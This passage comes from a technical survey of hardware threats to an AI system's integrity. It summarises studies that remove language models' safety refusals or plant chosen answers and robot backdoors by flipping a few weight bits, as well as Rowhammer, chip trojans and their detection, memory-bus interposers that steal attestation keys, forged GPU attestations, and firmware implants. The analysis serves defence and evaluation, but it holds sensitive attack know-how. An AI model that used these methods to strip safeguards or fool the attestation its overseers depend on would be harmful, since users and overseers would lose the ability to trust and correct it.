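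The researchers tried this on ten open models with between 1.5 and 70 billion weights. After 5 to 25 flips, the models gave harmful answers to between 80% and 98% of 159 test requests, compared with an average of 9% before. Their scores on ordinary tests fell by only 2.3 percentage points on average. Larger models were not clearly more resistant, as the largest gave harmful answers to 98% of the requests after 18 flips.

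An attacker may not need the exact model. Flips that the program found using an earlier training stage of the model Tülu 3 worked on the finished version 70% of the time, compared with 87% for flips chosen specifically for it. But flips transferred from one model to another had almost no effect unless the models shared both a design and their initial training.

### Making a model give a chosen wrong answer

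Removing refusals changes a model's behaviour broadly. In *TFL*, Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2026) tried to make a narrower change, to the answers to two chosen questions. Their program favours bit flips that make the attacker's chosen words more likely and penalises flips that lower the model's scores on unrelated tests. After three or four flips, depending on the number format, Qwen3-8B named William Henry Harrison as the first US president and Chimborazo as the highest mountain. Two other models needed 7 to 14 flips.

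Promoting an answer was much easier when the model already gave it a fairly high probability. Making Qwen3-8B name Harrison took one flip, but making it name "Sakiko", a name unrelated to the question, took eight. Replacing both answers with unrelated names took 32 flips and did more damage to the model's other abilities.

The side effects are hard to judge because Guo and colleagues give scores for models altered by PrisonBreak but not for the unaltered models. In 8-bit form, Qwen3-8B scored 68% on a general-knowledge test after 50 PrisonBreak flips, but only 48% after four TFL flips. The other two models showed similar gaps. An operator who regularly tested general knowledge might well notice the drop.

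Guo and colleagues also report that a single bit flip, chosen by their earlier method SBFA, cut an eight-billion-weight Llama 3.1 model's scores to zero on three tests. Such an attack would be effective sabotage, but the operator would notice it almost immediately.

For an AI enforcer, TFL is closer to the main concern than SBFA, because the model keeps working while giving an answer that an attacker chose. But changing the answers to two short factual questions is much narrower than permanently changing how a system interprets its founding rules. That change would have to hold across many situations that the attacker could not list in advance.

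### A robot that fails when it sees a red mug

*FlipVLA* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used bit flips to build a backdoor into models that control robots by turning camera images and a written instruction into movements. The trigger was an object in the robot's view, such as a red mug.

The attack resembles HAMLOCK but needs no trojan. Sixty flips make one channel inside the model respond strongly to the mug and weakly to everything else. Eight more flips, all in one weight that the channel feeds into, turn this response into a large disturbance in the robot's movements. Zhao and colleagues tested the attack on two models in four sets of simulated tasks. In one set, a model's success rate fell from 97.18% to 9.86% with the mug in view and rose from 97.6% to 98% without it.

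The researchers calculate attack success by multiplying the relative fall in performance with the trigger by the share of ordinary performance that remains. In this case, that is (97.18 − 9.86)/97.18 × 98/97.6, or about 90.2%, the lowest of the eight results; the highest was 100%. Performance without any added objects never fell by more than 1.5 percentage points.

The backdoor depended on which bits were flipped. In a comparison on one model, 68 random flips made the robot fail every time, with or without the mug. The chosen flips also caused some failures with orange mugs, so the backdoor was not perfectly selective. It made the robot fail but did not make it carry out a different task chosen by the attacker. All the robot tasks ran in simulation, and Zhao and colleagues don't report flipping any bits in real memory.

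### Flipping bits in real memory

The usual way to flip bits without opening a machine is Rowhammer. Memory chips store each bit as a small electric charge, which leaks away, so the machine has to refresh every row of cells many times a second. Reading one row repeatedly disturbs the rows next to it, and a weak cell can change its value before the next refresh. The attacker only needs to run a program on the machine, but can flip only the bits in weak cells, so they have to find those cells and then get the victim's data stored in them.

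Researchers first found Rowhammer bit flips in ordinary computer memory over a decade ago. Newer memory chips detect rows that a program opens unusually often and refresh the neighbouring rows early, but attackers can overload this defence by also opening many decoy rows. *GPUHammer* (2025) describes the first Rowhammer attack on the GDDR6 memory of NVIDIA GPUs, in which bit flips reduced the accuracy of machine-learning models by up to 80%.

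That attack produced only about 16 flips per gigabyte. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) worked out when the memory's defence was active and concentrated on their target rows the rest of the time. With error correction off, they produced between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four types of NVIDIA workstation GPU.

Among the language-model studies, PrisonBreak has the clearest result on real memory. Coalson and colleagues used Rowhammer on an NVIDIA A6000 to remove the refusals of five models, with success rates of 69% to 91%, even though the memory had only two usable weak locations. They assume that the operator has switched off error correction and that the GPU is shared and moves idle models out of its memory and back, which presumably lets different weights land on the same weak cells in turn.

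Guo and colleagues used Rowhammer on an old desktop computer and found about 5.5 million bits they could flip, but they don't report a separate success rate for flips in real memory. The computer's two 4-gigabyte memory modules were also too small to hold an eight-billion-weight model at 16 bits per weight, which takes about 16 gigabytes.

Lin and colleagues found no bit flips on the GPUs they tested with HBM, the stacked memory that most large AI accelerators use, or on newer GPUs with GDDR6. This doesn't prove those chips are safe, and the researchers suggest that others could extend their methods to newer GPUs. For now, the experiments are better evidence about workstation GPUs than about the largest AI servers.

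A technician who could replace the drive that holds the model may not need Rowhammer, because they could change 25 bits in the file instead. Bit flips in memory disappear when the operator reloads a clean copy, but a change to the file would return with every reload.

### Error-correcting memory

NVIDIA recommends error-correcting memory as the main defence against Rowhammer on GPUs. This memory stores a short code alongside the data. On the workstation GPUs that Lin and colleagues studied, each 16 bytes of data has one byte of code, which can correct one flipped bit and detect two. Three flipped bits can look like a single error, in which case the memory mistakenly flips a fourth bit and reports that the data is correct.

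This should stop an attack like PrisonBreak, which relies on isolated bit flips in separate weights. It uses 6.25% of the memory and can slow the GPU by up to 10%, which gives operators a reason to switch it off.

Lin and colleagues showed that error correction can fail. With it on, their attack on an A6000 GPU caused 94 errors that the memory detected but couldn't correct, and one that it missed. They used the missed error to gain administrator privileges on the host computer. They could also exploit some of the detected errors if a common protection on the host was off, because the GPU kept running for about 10 milliseconds after each one. Finding suitable bits took about four days, and the attack took less than two minutes. They did not use the errors to alter a language model, but an attacker with administrator privileges could probably overwrite its weights directly.

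An attentive operator would have some warning, since the detected errors crashed the GPU about once an hour. The GPU also counts the errors it corrects, though Lin and colleagues found that the counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand corrections. Error correction doesn't stop someone from writing altered weights in the normal way, because the memory calculates a new code for them.

### Checking the stored weights

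Operators can also check the weights by computing a cryptographic fingerprint of a clean copy and comparing it with the fingerprint of the weights in memory. Changing even one bit changes the fingerprint. Reading a 16-gigabyte model at 500 gigabytes a second takes about 0.03 seconds, plus the time to compute the fingerprint, so frequent checks seem practical. If a check fails, the operator can reload the model.

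Such a check should catch the flips in PrisonBreak, TFL and FlipVLA, as long as the copy it compares against is clean and the attack lasts until the next check. It is less useful against HAMLOCK. A customer who had trained the original model could in principle spot the changed neurons, but Amgain and colleagues consider it practically impossible to read the weights back from a finished custom device. A trojan that changed only activations or logits would pass the check because it would leave the weights intact. If a suspect chip computes its own fingerprint, a trojan could in principle alter that result too.

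Bhunia suggested two other defences to Help Net Security. One is to monitor the model's internal activity for anomalies while it runs, which would have to be done on hardware the operator has more reason to trust. The other is to examine the manufactured silicon for the added circuits, however small.

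## How well inspection and testing find altered chips

Engineers who suspect a chip has been altered can measure its power consumption or timing against a chip they know to be clean, or compare images of its circuits with the layout file. Both methods are meant to find changes made after the design was finished, so they rely on the design being clean. Analysing the design before manufacture helps check this, but it can't reveal anything the foundry adds later.

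### Measuring power and timing

Extra circuitry usually draws a little power even before its payload activates. In 2007, Agrawal and colleagues at IBM proposed looking for this extra power use. Rohatgi, one of the group, outlined the method in a talk at Stanford, *Trojan Detection using IC Fingerprinting*. Engineers measure the power consumption, temperature or electromagnetic emissions of a few chips from a batch, then take those chips apart to confirm that they are genuine. The measurements serve as a "fingerprint", and engineers use statistical tests to compare the remaining chips with it, which doesn't damage them.

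Trojans are hard to detect by measurement because no two chips are exactly alike. Jin and Makris, in *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Path Delay Fingerprint*, put manufacturing variation at up to 7.5% in either direction, whereas the trojans in the IBM study took up between 0.01% and 1.4% of the circuit's area. Measuring the same chip many times averages out the instrument's noise but not the differences between chips. The IBM team used statistics to separate a trojan's effect from this variation in simulated power consumption, and reported much the same detection limits that Becker and colleagues later gave for power measurements. Rohatgi acknowledged that finding even smaller trojans in chips with tens or hundreds of millions of transistors would require changes to how engineers design chips, and the largest chips now have billions.

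Jin and Makris measured timing instead, because a trojan too small to affect total power can still slow down the path it sits on. They simulated 990 clean copies and 800 altered copies of a small encryption circuit, and recorded 10,432 delays for each copy. The method found every trojan that changed a signal, even though each took up only 0.13% of the circuit. It was less reliable on a trojan about six times larger that only counted events on a wire, which suggests that how a trojan connects to the circuit can matter more than its size in timing tests.

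An attacker can also design a trojan to evade these tests. Jin and Sullivan built one that uses power gating, which cuts power to idle circuitry, and showed that it could escape advanced fingerprinting while dormant. They suggest continuously monitoring a chip's power consumption while it is in service. A University of Waterloo thesis, *Mitigating Hardware Trojan Risks in the Global IC Supply Chain*, found that power measurements clearly show when a trojan activates, but that using random inputs to activate it is impractical. The thesis also describes sensors, built into 28-nanometre chips, that correctly classified every device as clean or altered, though this result covers only one benchmark trojan.

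A change to the masks, like a trojan in the design text, leaves no clean chips for comparison, so only the destructive check of the first few chips can reveal it.

### Comparing the silicon with the layout file

In *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), Puschner, Moos and colleagues tested how well such a check works on four chips, made with 90-, 65-, 40- and 28-nanometre processes. The chips contained 3,410,580 standard cells in total. A "red team" planted ten differences in each chip, and a "blue team" searched for them without knowing where they were.

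The red team could not alter chips that were already finished, so Moos, who had designed the chips for his doctorate, changed the layout files instead, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*. The test therefore used unaltered chips and altered layout files. This makes little difference to a program that only compares the two, but it meant that nobody had to make a working trojan. The red team also chose the positions of the changes at random, whereas a real attacker would choose changes that were useful and hard to see.

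The blue team milled and etched away the back of each chip and photographed the lowest layer with a scanning electron microscope. They stitched thousands of images together and aligned them with the layout. Their software then searched for vias wherever the layout showed a filler cell, which only occupies empty space. Vias are small metal connections between layers that appear as bright dots in logic cells. The software also compared each of the other cells with a reference picture of its type to see whether a different cell had replaced it.

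| Process | Cells | Added cells found | Replaced cells found | False alarms | Microscope time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 | 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 | 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 | 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 | 36 hours |

The blue team found 37 of the 40 differences. The three it missed were among the six replaced cells in the 28-nanometre chip. Six is too few to establish a detection rate for replaced cells at that size. With three of the six found, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 12% to 88%.

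The 517 false alarms are few for 3.4 million cells, and the researchers attribute 161 of them to dust or debris. But someone has to check each one by hand, and at the 28-nanometre chip's rate, a chip with a billion cells would produce about 245,000 false alarms.

Large chips would also take a long time to image. The 36 hours of imaging covered less than one square millimetre. At that speed, one microscope would need almost three and a half years to image an 800-square-millimetre chip, roughly the size of a large AI accelerator. More or faster microscopes would shorten this, though smaller circuits would probably need more detailed images.

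### Opposite cells that look identical

The Bochum researchers hoped that better images and software would catch the changes they had missed. They published their data, which Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues reanalysed in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (March 2026).

The software compares only the positions of the vias in the pictures. For each cell type, it combines 50 examples into a typical pattern and discards any dot that most of the examples lack. The similarity of two patterns is the share of their vias that match. If two cells have 16 vias between them and 12 line up, the score is 12/16, or 0.75.

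The new method found all 24 replaced cells, including the three missed in 2023. It cut false alarms about replaced cells from 136 to 30 on the 90-nanometre chip and from 343 to 91 on the 28-nanometre chip. False alarms rose slightly on the 40-nanometre chip, from 11 to 16. They rose from 6 to more than 5,000 on the 65-nanometre chip because the software misidentified bright flaws in the images as vias. Dorschel and colleagues recommend using both methods together.

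They then looked for cells that an attacker could swap undetected. In the 28-nanometre library, five pairs of cells had different functions but identical via patterns. The 90- and 40-nanometre libraries each had one such pair, and the 65-nanometre library had none, though some of its pairs came close. Most of the identical pairs have opposite functions. For example, an inverter can have the same via pattern as a buffer, which passes its input on unchanged. The swaps planted in 2023 presumably didn't involve identical pairs, which would explain why the method found all of them even though it can't detect some others.

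A sharper microscope would not solve this, because the vias are in the same places. Imaging that reveals dopants could in principle distinguish some of the pairs, and might also expose the dopant-level trojans that Becker and colleagues proposed. However, Dorschel and colleagues expect it to be costly and difficult across a whole chip. They also predict that the problem will get worse in newer processes. The average similarity between cells was between 0.35 and 0.37 in the three older libraries and 0.5 at 28 nanometres. The trend is plausible but rests on a single 28-nanometre library.

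To show what such swaps could do, the researchers put a backdoor in Ibex, a small processor. Swapping two cells in a 28-nanometre version, or three in a 65-nanometre version, made the circuit that checks a program's privileges approve every request. The swaps didn't require moving any wires. Any program could then read secret keys or bypass the checks on startup software. The backdoor existed only as a layout, and nobody manufactured it.

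The alteration was also always active, so a program that tried something forbidden and succeeded would expose it. Dorschel and colleagues say that adding a trigger would take many more swaps. It would also be hard to alter an AI system's answers this way, because an inverted cell in the arithmetic circuits would constantly produce errors, which ordinary tests would probably catch.

### Barring the look-alikes

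Dorschel and colleagues propose configuring the design software not to use the look-alike cells. In the 28-nanometre library, this rules out nine cell types, and the software can build the same logic from others. On the Ibex design, the ban increased area by 0.013% and power by 0.022%, and worsened timing by 0.047%.

An attacker could still take a barred cell from the foundry's library, but the swap would be visible because the design would no longer contain a cell that looked just like it. Some of the remaining pairs differ by only one via, so telling them apart still requires clean images. The researchers also want foundries to give every cell type its own via pattern.

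This protects against someone who swaps standard cells, such as a person who intercepts the layout file or a single foundry employee with access to it. Dorschel and colleagues concede that no defence is practical against an essentially unrestricted attacker. A foundry whose management was part of the plot would be nearly that unrestricted. It could change the doping, or redraw parts of the chip without swapping one library cell for another. An AI enforcer's overseers would therefore still have to trust the foundry to some extent, however carefully they inspected its chips.

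### Research has fallen behind the newest chips

The smallest process in the Bochum tests, 28 nanometres, dates from about 2010. Leading AI accelerators are made with processes labelled below 10 nanometres, and there is little public evidence that anyone can inspect such chips reliably.

In *SoK*, Karadağ, Klix and colleagues (2026) reviewed 187 papers on hardware reverse engineering, the work of reconstructing a circuit from a finished chip or its configuration data. Most of the papers that gave a process size for ordinary chips covered processes from 180 to 28 nanometres. Only four covered FinFET processes, which use upright, fin-shaped transistors and arrived around 2012. None covered the gate-all-around transistors that manufacturers introduced around 2022. Karadağ and colleagues conclude that current processes "cannot be properly verified".

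That claim may be too strong if it includes secret work. According to the same review, the equipment costs millions of dollars and is used mainly for national security and supply-chain assurance, so government laboratories may well be ahead of the published research. Checking a chip against a known layout is also easier than reconstructing an unknown one. But the published work is hard to rely on even for older chips. Only 30 of the papers had released tools or data, and the reviewers could reproduce the key results of just seven. Software trained to recognise the parts of one chip often does poorly on another, because materials, shapes and image quality vary.

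### How many chips to destroy

Microscope inspection destroys the chip, so a buyer can inspect only a sample. If a fraction f of a large batch is altered and the inspection never makes a mistake, the chance of finding at least one altered chip among n is

P = 1 − (1 − f)^n.

If 1% of the batch is altered, the chance that a sample of 100 destroyed chips includes at least one altered chip is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Destroying 300 raises the chance to about 95%. If only 0.1% of the batch is altered, destroying 300 chips gives a 26% chance, and reaching 95% takes about 3,000.

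Sampling works best against changes to the masks, where perfectly inspecting one chip is enough to find them. It works very badly against a targeted attack. If an attacker alters one chip in a batch of 10,000, destructively inspecting 300 chips has only a 3% chance of finding it.

Inspections can also miss altered chips. If 1% of a batch is altered and an inspection detects an altered chip only half the time, the chance of finding at least one by inspecting 300 chips falls from 95% to 78%. Imaging 300 chips at 36 hours each would take one microscope about 15 months, even if each chip were as small as the 28-nanometre test chip.

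Even perfect inspection of a sample cannot detect a chip that someone swaps afterwards, in a warehouse or during a repair. *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon* (Huang, 2023) describes this as a gap between the time of checking and the time of use. To close it, an operator would have to inspect the installed chip without damaging it.

### Looking through the back of a chip

Huang's method works because silicon becomes transparent to infrared light at wavelengths between about 1,000 and 1,100 nanometres. An ordinary digital camera without its infrared filter can detect some of this light. Huang shone 1,070-nanometre light through the back of chips already soldered to circuit boards and photographed the reflections from the metal just beyond the transistors.

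His sharpest image had one pixel for every 1.13 micrometres, close to the limit for that wavelength. A logic gate in a 28-nanometre process is only about 0.8 micrometres tall, so the camera cannot show individual gates clearly, and gates in current AI chips are even smaller. The camera can show the number and size of large blocks such as memories. That would expose a large added circuit or a substitute chip with a different overall structure, but not a few swapped cells.

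Huang suggests combining the pictures with a self-test so complex that a trojan would need a lot of extra circuitry to fake the right answers. The self-test is meant to detect small changes, and the pictures are meant to reveal the extra circuitry. He has not demonstrated the combination, and he recommends it for small security chips rather than every chip in a system. The root of trust in an AI server would be a natural candidate. The back of the silicon must be exposed for the pictures, so technicians would have to remove any cooling equipment covering it.

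X-ray ptychography, which reconstructs an image from the way X-rays scatter, can show the pattern of transistors without damaging the chip. But it needs a synchrotron, an X-ray source the size of a building, and few exist. Shipping the chip there and back also gives couriers another chance to replace it.

### Checking the design before manufacture

Tracing where information can go is one way to look for a trojan in the design itself. *Hardware Trojan Detection through Information Flow Security Verification* (2018) describes software that checks whether a secret can leak and whether something can tamper with a protected part of the circuit. The software found all six public test trojans that tamper with a circuit's operation.

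The analyst first has to decide what to protect. One of the six trojans changed the address from which a processor fetches its program, and the researchers found it by marking one bit of that address for protection. They acknowledge that deciding what to mark is harder for tampering than for leaks, where the secret is usually obvious. As with T-TER's guard wires, an AI accelerator would probably have a very long list of things to protect.

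### Claims about machine-learning detectors

Machine learning might reduce the need for such choices by recognising suspicious circuitry directly, but accuracy figures for these detectors can mislead. The backdoor in the Illinois processor made up about 0.08% of its gates, so a program that labelled every gate harmless would be 99.9% accurate and still miss the backdoor. To judge a detector, readers need to know how many trojans it missed, how many false alarms it raised, and whether the test designs resembled those it had trained on. Leading detectors did badly on large circuits in tests by Popryho and colleagues, which shows how much this resemblance matters.

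*VeriChat* (Saha, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that answers questions about hardware security and can run standard checks on a design. Its reported score of 87.73% is the share of factual claims in the assistant's answers to 40 questions that a human expert judged correct, not a detection rate.

The evidence that VeriChat can detect trojans comes from a single demonstration. The researchers hid a trojan in a small part of an encryption circuit, where it leaked the key through a status light after a particular sequence of three bytes. VeriChat flagged seven storage bits that the circuit shouldn't need. It then wrote a simulation that supplied the right three bytes and showed the leak. Its third attempt at a formal check proved that the light could turn on when it should have stayed off.

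This was a fairly easy test. The extra storage elements had names such as "trojan_armed" and "leak_bit_cnt", which no real attacker would use. The three-byte trigger was also much shorter than the 64-bit one in King and colleagues' calculation. A random sequence of three bytes matches it once in 2^24 (about 16.8 million) tries on average, so a chip receiving 100 million random bytes a second would activate it about six times a second.

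Help Net Security's *A hardware security AI assistant that checks chips for hidden backdoors* points out that one team designed, planted and found the trojan, and that an attack nobody has seen before would be a harder test. The assistant, VeriChat, may still save engineers time by running several checks from one conversation. But about one in eight of its factual claims was wrong, so an engineer would have to verify its reports, including any that a design was clean.

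## Experiments with physical access to a running server

A technician can open a server's case, add parts and connect equipment, but can't redesign its chips. Researchers have tested what someone could do with that access, including on servers designed to hide data from their own operators.

### How encrypted memory is meant to keep the owner out

A customer who rents a server normally has to trust whoever runs it, because an administrator can read or change anything in its memory. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a processor feature meant to make most of that trust unnecessary. On Intel servers, SGX protects part of a program, and TDX protects a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer that runs on a shared server. AMD's equivalent of TDX is SEV-SNP, and NVIDIA offers Confidential Computing for its GPUs. The processor stops all other software, including the operating system, from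 reading the protected area. It also encrypts the data before sending it to the memory modules.

The customer relies on attestation to know that this protection is working. The processor signs a statement that includes a fingerprint of the protected software, using a key that the manufacturer certifies. The overseers of an AI enforcer could use attestation to check that a distant server was running the approved software, but only as long as nobody had copied the key.

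The encryption on server processors has a known weakness. If K is the key, A the memory address and P the data, the processor stores

C = E_K(A, P).

Because the memory encryption is deterministic, storing the same data at the same address always gives the same encrypted value. Someone who watches the memory traffic can't decrypt it directly, but can see when a value repeats. If they can also get the processor to store values they already know, they can build a dictionary of encrypted values and the data they represent.

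Intel's first version of SGX, for personal computers, avoided this by changing the encryption with every write. Goodin (2025), in *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, explains that this was practical because that version only had to protect a few hundred megabytes. Servers may need to encrypt terabytes, and the stronger method would slow them down severely.

### Three attacks on the memory bus

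In September and October 2025, university researchers published three attacks that exploit this weakness. Each uses an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its slot.

| Attack | Memory type | Protection defeated | Equipment cost | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Under €50 | Reads and changes protected data |
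| WireTap | DDR4 | Intel SGX | Under $1,000 | Reads secrets |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Under $1,000 | Reads secrets |

*An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (2019) described tapping the memory bus, but the equipment was thought to cost about $170,000. Chuang, Seto and colleagues later built their equipment for *TEE.fail* from second-hand parts with tweezers and a simple soldering iron, and one version fits in a briefcase.

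TEE.fail matters most for current servers because it works on DDR5, the newer type of memory. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists the company's fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and the Xeon 6 as affected. The attacker also needs control of the kernel, the innermost part of the operating system. The interposer captures traffic on only one of at least 16 memory channels, so the attacker must make the operating system place the targeted data on that channel. A technician without administrator access could not do this alone.

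Chuang and colleagues used the interposer to steal the key behind Intel's attestations. To sign a message, the processor picks a fresh secret number k and computes

s = (h + r × d)/k (mod n),

where d is the private key, h is a fingerprint of the message, r is a number derived from k, and n is a fixed public number. The signature consists of r and s. Anyone who learns k for a single signature can rearrange the formula to get the private key:

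d = (s × k − h)/r (mod n).

The processor handles k a few bits at a time and looks up each group of bits in a table. If k has 256 bits and each group has four, for example, the table has 16 entries and the processor makes 64 lookups. The researchers worked out what each entry looked like when encrypted, then matched the lookups to the entries, which let them recover k after observing only one signature.

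This takes three minutes according to Goodin, and about 15 according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual. Either would fit easily into a repair visit. The attacker can then remove the interposer, because the stolen key works without it.

TEE.fail and WireTap only read data, so neither directly changes a computation. But the stolen key lets the server's owner run any software without protection and still send the customer a valid attestation. According to the forum post, TEE.fail forged an attestation with a nonsensical software fingerprint, and it passed Intel's check at the highest trust level.

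Battering RAM can change a computation directly. Its interposer alters the address signals so that two addresses lead to the same place in memory, which lets the attacker reach protected data through a second address. Intel describes the result as arbitrary read and write access to SGX-protected memory. The WireTap team told The Hacker News (2025) that WireTap mainly breaches confidentiality, while Battering RAM mostly breaches integrity.

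The same researchers had published a similar attack, BadRAM, in 2024, and Intel and AMD responded with software fixes. Those fixes don't stop Battering RAM. SecurityWeek reported that its interposer can stay inactive to avoid detection. KU Leuven, the Belgian university where several of the researchers work, says the attack leaves no trace and names data-centre maintenance staff as possible attackers. However, the attack works only on DDR4 memory, which operators are gradually replacing.

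None of the three teams reported changing an AI model's answers. The interposers need a memory slot, so they can't be fitted to the stacked memory on large AI accelerators, which is sealed into the same package as the processor. An attacker could more plausibly reach a model's weights while they pass through the server's main memory on their way to the accelerator.

### Borrowed attestations from NVIDIA GPUs

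Chuang and colleagues bypassed NVIDIA's protection without touching a GPU's memory. A GPU with Confidential Computing can issue a report attesting that it is genuine and that its protection is on, but the report isn't tied to the virtual machine using the GPU. An attacker can therefore obtain a valid report from a GPU in another computer and present it as coming from their own. By also forging a TDX attestation, the attacker can make an unprotected machine look fully protected.

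The researchers demonstrated this on two applications, one for running code notebooks and the other for chatting with a language model. Both passed NVIDIA's attestation while running without any protection. The protection is available on NVIDIA's H100, H200, B100 and B200 server GPUs.

The demonstration was about privacy. The server's owner could read a conversation that a user might believe was secret. For an AI enforcer, the greater danger is that the owner could run a different model. Overseers could not detect this from these attestations alone, but they could still compare the system's answers with those of a trusted copy.

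### The chipmakers' replies

Intel, AMD and NVIDIA exclude physical attacks from the threats their TEEs are meant to stop. Intel has not assigned the attacks an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws, and it told Chuang and colleagues that no update could fix the encryption in existing processors. Intel told Goodin that fuller protection would make the servers significantly more expensive to own. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no mitigation. NVIDIA told Goodin that physical security reduces the risk.

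Intel's position is at least consistent with the limits it published for its server encryption in 2021. But customers could easily have missed them. Goodin found more than a dozen organisations making confusing or false claims about what TEEs protect against. NVIDIA itself had said its TEE protects against "anyone with physical access to the servers".

The companies are right that good data centre security makes these attacks much harder. The forum post describes armed guards and biometric locks at Google's sites, and notes that smuggling in an interposer and retrieving the data would probably involve several people, any of whom might reveal the plan. These obstacles are a strong defence against an intruder but a weaker one against an authorised technician, especially in an AI data centre where staff open servers every day.

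Software can make the attacks harder by storing a changing counter beside each piece of data, so that the encrypted values don't repeat. The scheme that Chuang and colleagues suggested to Goodin adds a 64-bit counter to every 64 bits of data, which doubles the memory the protected data needs.

### What changed in 2026

The hardware weakness remains, and according to *TEE Anchor* (September 2026), waiting for robust hardware fixes is not realistic. The main change has been an effort to show customers who controls a server, so that they can reject servers controlled by unknown parties. In July 2026, Intel engineers Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney proposed a format for signed statements that a particular machine belongs to a named owner (*A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)*). Cloud companies could issue these statements for their own servers.

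The forum post reports that Amazon and Microsoft already provide a comparable assurance for their clouds, but that Google had none for ordinary virtual machines using TDX or SEV-SNP. It also notes that Intel had not yet released the tools its scheme requires. Some blockchain projects have people inspect servers and vouch for their location instead.

These schemes help much more against a stranger running a server at home than against the owner or the owner's staff, because knowing who owns a server doesn't reveal whether someone has opened its case. A technician who stole the key from an approved machine could presumably forge attestations in that machine's name until someone reset its identity or withdrew the approval.

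A regime could instead have several independent operators run the same computation and compare the results. According to the forum post, this makes tampering easier to detect, because one honest operator is enough to expose a difference. But secrets become harder to keep, because any operator who holds them could leak them. This could be a good tradeoff for an AI enforcer whose main requirement is that nobody alters its decisions, provided the operators don't all use the same technicians or suppliers.

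### Small implants on circuit boards

An interposer is a temporary tool, but a technician could also leave an implant behind. In October 2018, Bloomberg reported that Chinese agents had hidden tiny chips on server boards, but the companies involved denied the report. Security researcher Trammell Hudson tested whether such an implant could work and presented his results that December at the Chaos Communication Congress, a hacker conference in Germany.

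Hudson targeted the management controller on a Supermicro server board. The controller loads its firmware from a separate memory chip over a few wires. His device sat on one of these wires and changed some of the data as it passed, which made the controller run commands he had chosen. Someone who removed the memory chip and read its contents would have found nothing wrong, because the device changed the data on the way to the controller.

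This gives an attacker control of the controller, which they could then use to change the server's software. Hudson demonstrated only the first step. He used a prototype rather than a finished miniature chip, so his work is good evidence that the method is feasible, but it doesn't show that anyone had used it.

In 2019, the security researcher Monta Elkins hid a working implant in a Cisco firewall, a device that controls which traffic may enter a network. He took a chip about five millimetres across from a $2 hobbyist circuit board and soldered it inside the firewall, using tools and parts that cost roughly $200. When the device started up, the chip sent commands through the firewall's maintenance port, as an administrator with a cable would, and used the password-recovery function to create a new administrator account.

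Elkins's implant changed the firewall's settings rather than the results of any calculation. An attacker could use the new account to enter the network behind the firewall, but would still have to find and alter the AI system there. The extra account might also reveal the implant to an administrator who checked the list of users.

### Management firmware that passes its checks

Altered firmware can have much the same effect as an implant and leaves no extra part to find. To prevent this, the management controller usually checks the manufacturer's signature before accepting new firmware. In September 2025, the security company Binarly described two flaws that allowed attackers to bypass this check on some Supermicro boards.

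The firmware file contains a table that lists the parts that the controller checks. Binarly found that an attacker could put an untouched copy of the original code elsewhere in the file and edit the table so that the controller checked that copy and then ran the altered code. The signature was still valid because the checked data hadn't changed. One of the flaws got around Supermicro's fix for an earlier problem that NVIDIA researchers had found. The other also bypassed the startup check by the controller's root of trust.

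To use either flaw, an attacker needs administrator access to the controller, and a technician who updates firmware may well have it. The altered firmware would remain after the operating system is reinstalled and could then help the attacker change the newly installed software, though Binarly did not demonstrate any change to an AI system. Supermicro has released fixes.

Attackers have already used malicious management firmware outside the laboratory. In December 2021, the Iranian security company Amnpardaz reported malware it called iLOBleed on Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) servers in Iran. The malware was hidden in the firmware of iLO, HPE's management controller, and repeatedly wiped the servers' disks. This was sabotage that the victims would almost certainly have noticed, rather than a subtle change to the servers' results.

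They could easily have missed the cause, however. When an administrator tried to update the controller's firmware, iLOBleed blocked the update, faked the installation and displayed the new version number. Amnpardaz found that the login page still had the older version's design, which revealed that the update hadn't been installed. The attackers didn't necessarily need physical access to the servers, since they could have installed the malware over the network or from the server's own operating system.

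## Privileged subsystems and undocumented functions in chips on sale

Intel and AMD build a small extra processor into chips they sell. It starts before the main processor, runs only firmware the manufacturer has signed, and can reach parts of the machine that the owner's software can't. Neither company hides its existence, but a buyer can't see it on the board, unlike a server's management controller, which is a separate chip. Outsiders have also found functions in commercial chips that no manual mentioned, and have argued about whether engineers left them in for testing, by mistake, or on purpose.

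### The Intel Management Engine

Intel has put the Management Engine (ME) in its chipsets since 2008. It is a microcontroller inside the Platform Controller Hub, the chip that carries almost all traffic between the main processor and attached devices. According to Positive Technologies' *Disabling Intel ME 11 via undocumented mode*, this position gives the ME access to almost all the data on the computer. Anyone who ran their own code on it could take over the machine.

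Version 11, which the security company studied in 2017, has a core derived from the Intel 486 processor. It runs a modified version of MINIX, a small operating system, and has its own file system and encryption hardware. It mainly prepares the computer's hardware, manages the power supply and starts the main processor.

On many business computers the ME also runs Active Management Technology (AMT), which lets administrators control a machine over the network. Microsoft explains that AMT has its own network software and works even when the main processor is off. An owner can turn off AMT, but Intel documents no way to turn off the ME, which people often confuse with AMT.

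### How far an owner can switch it off

The computer won't start without a valid copy of the ME's firmware, so users can't delete it entirely. Volunteers have written a program, me_cleaner, that removes the parts the computer doesn't need. The machine may still shut down after about 30 minutes, because the ME enters a time-limited recovery mode. The program could cut earlier versions of the firmware to 90 kilobytes, but it could cut version 11 only to 650.

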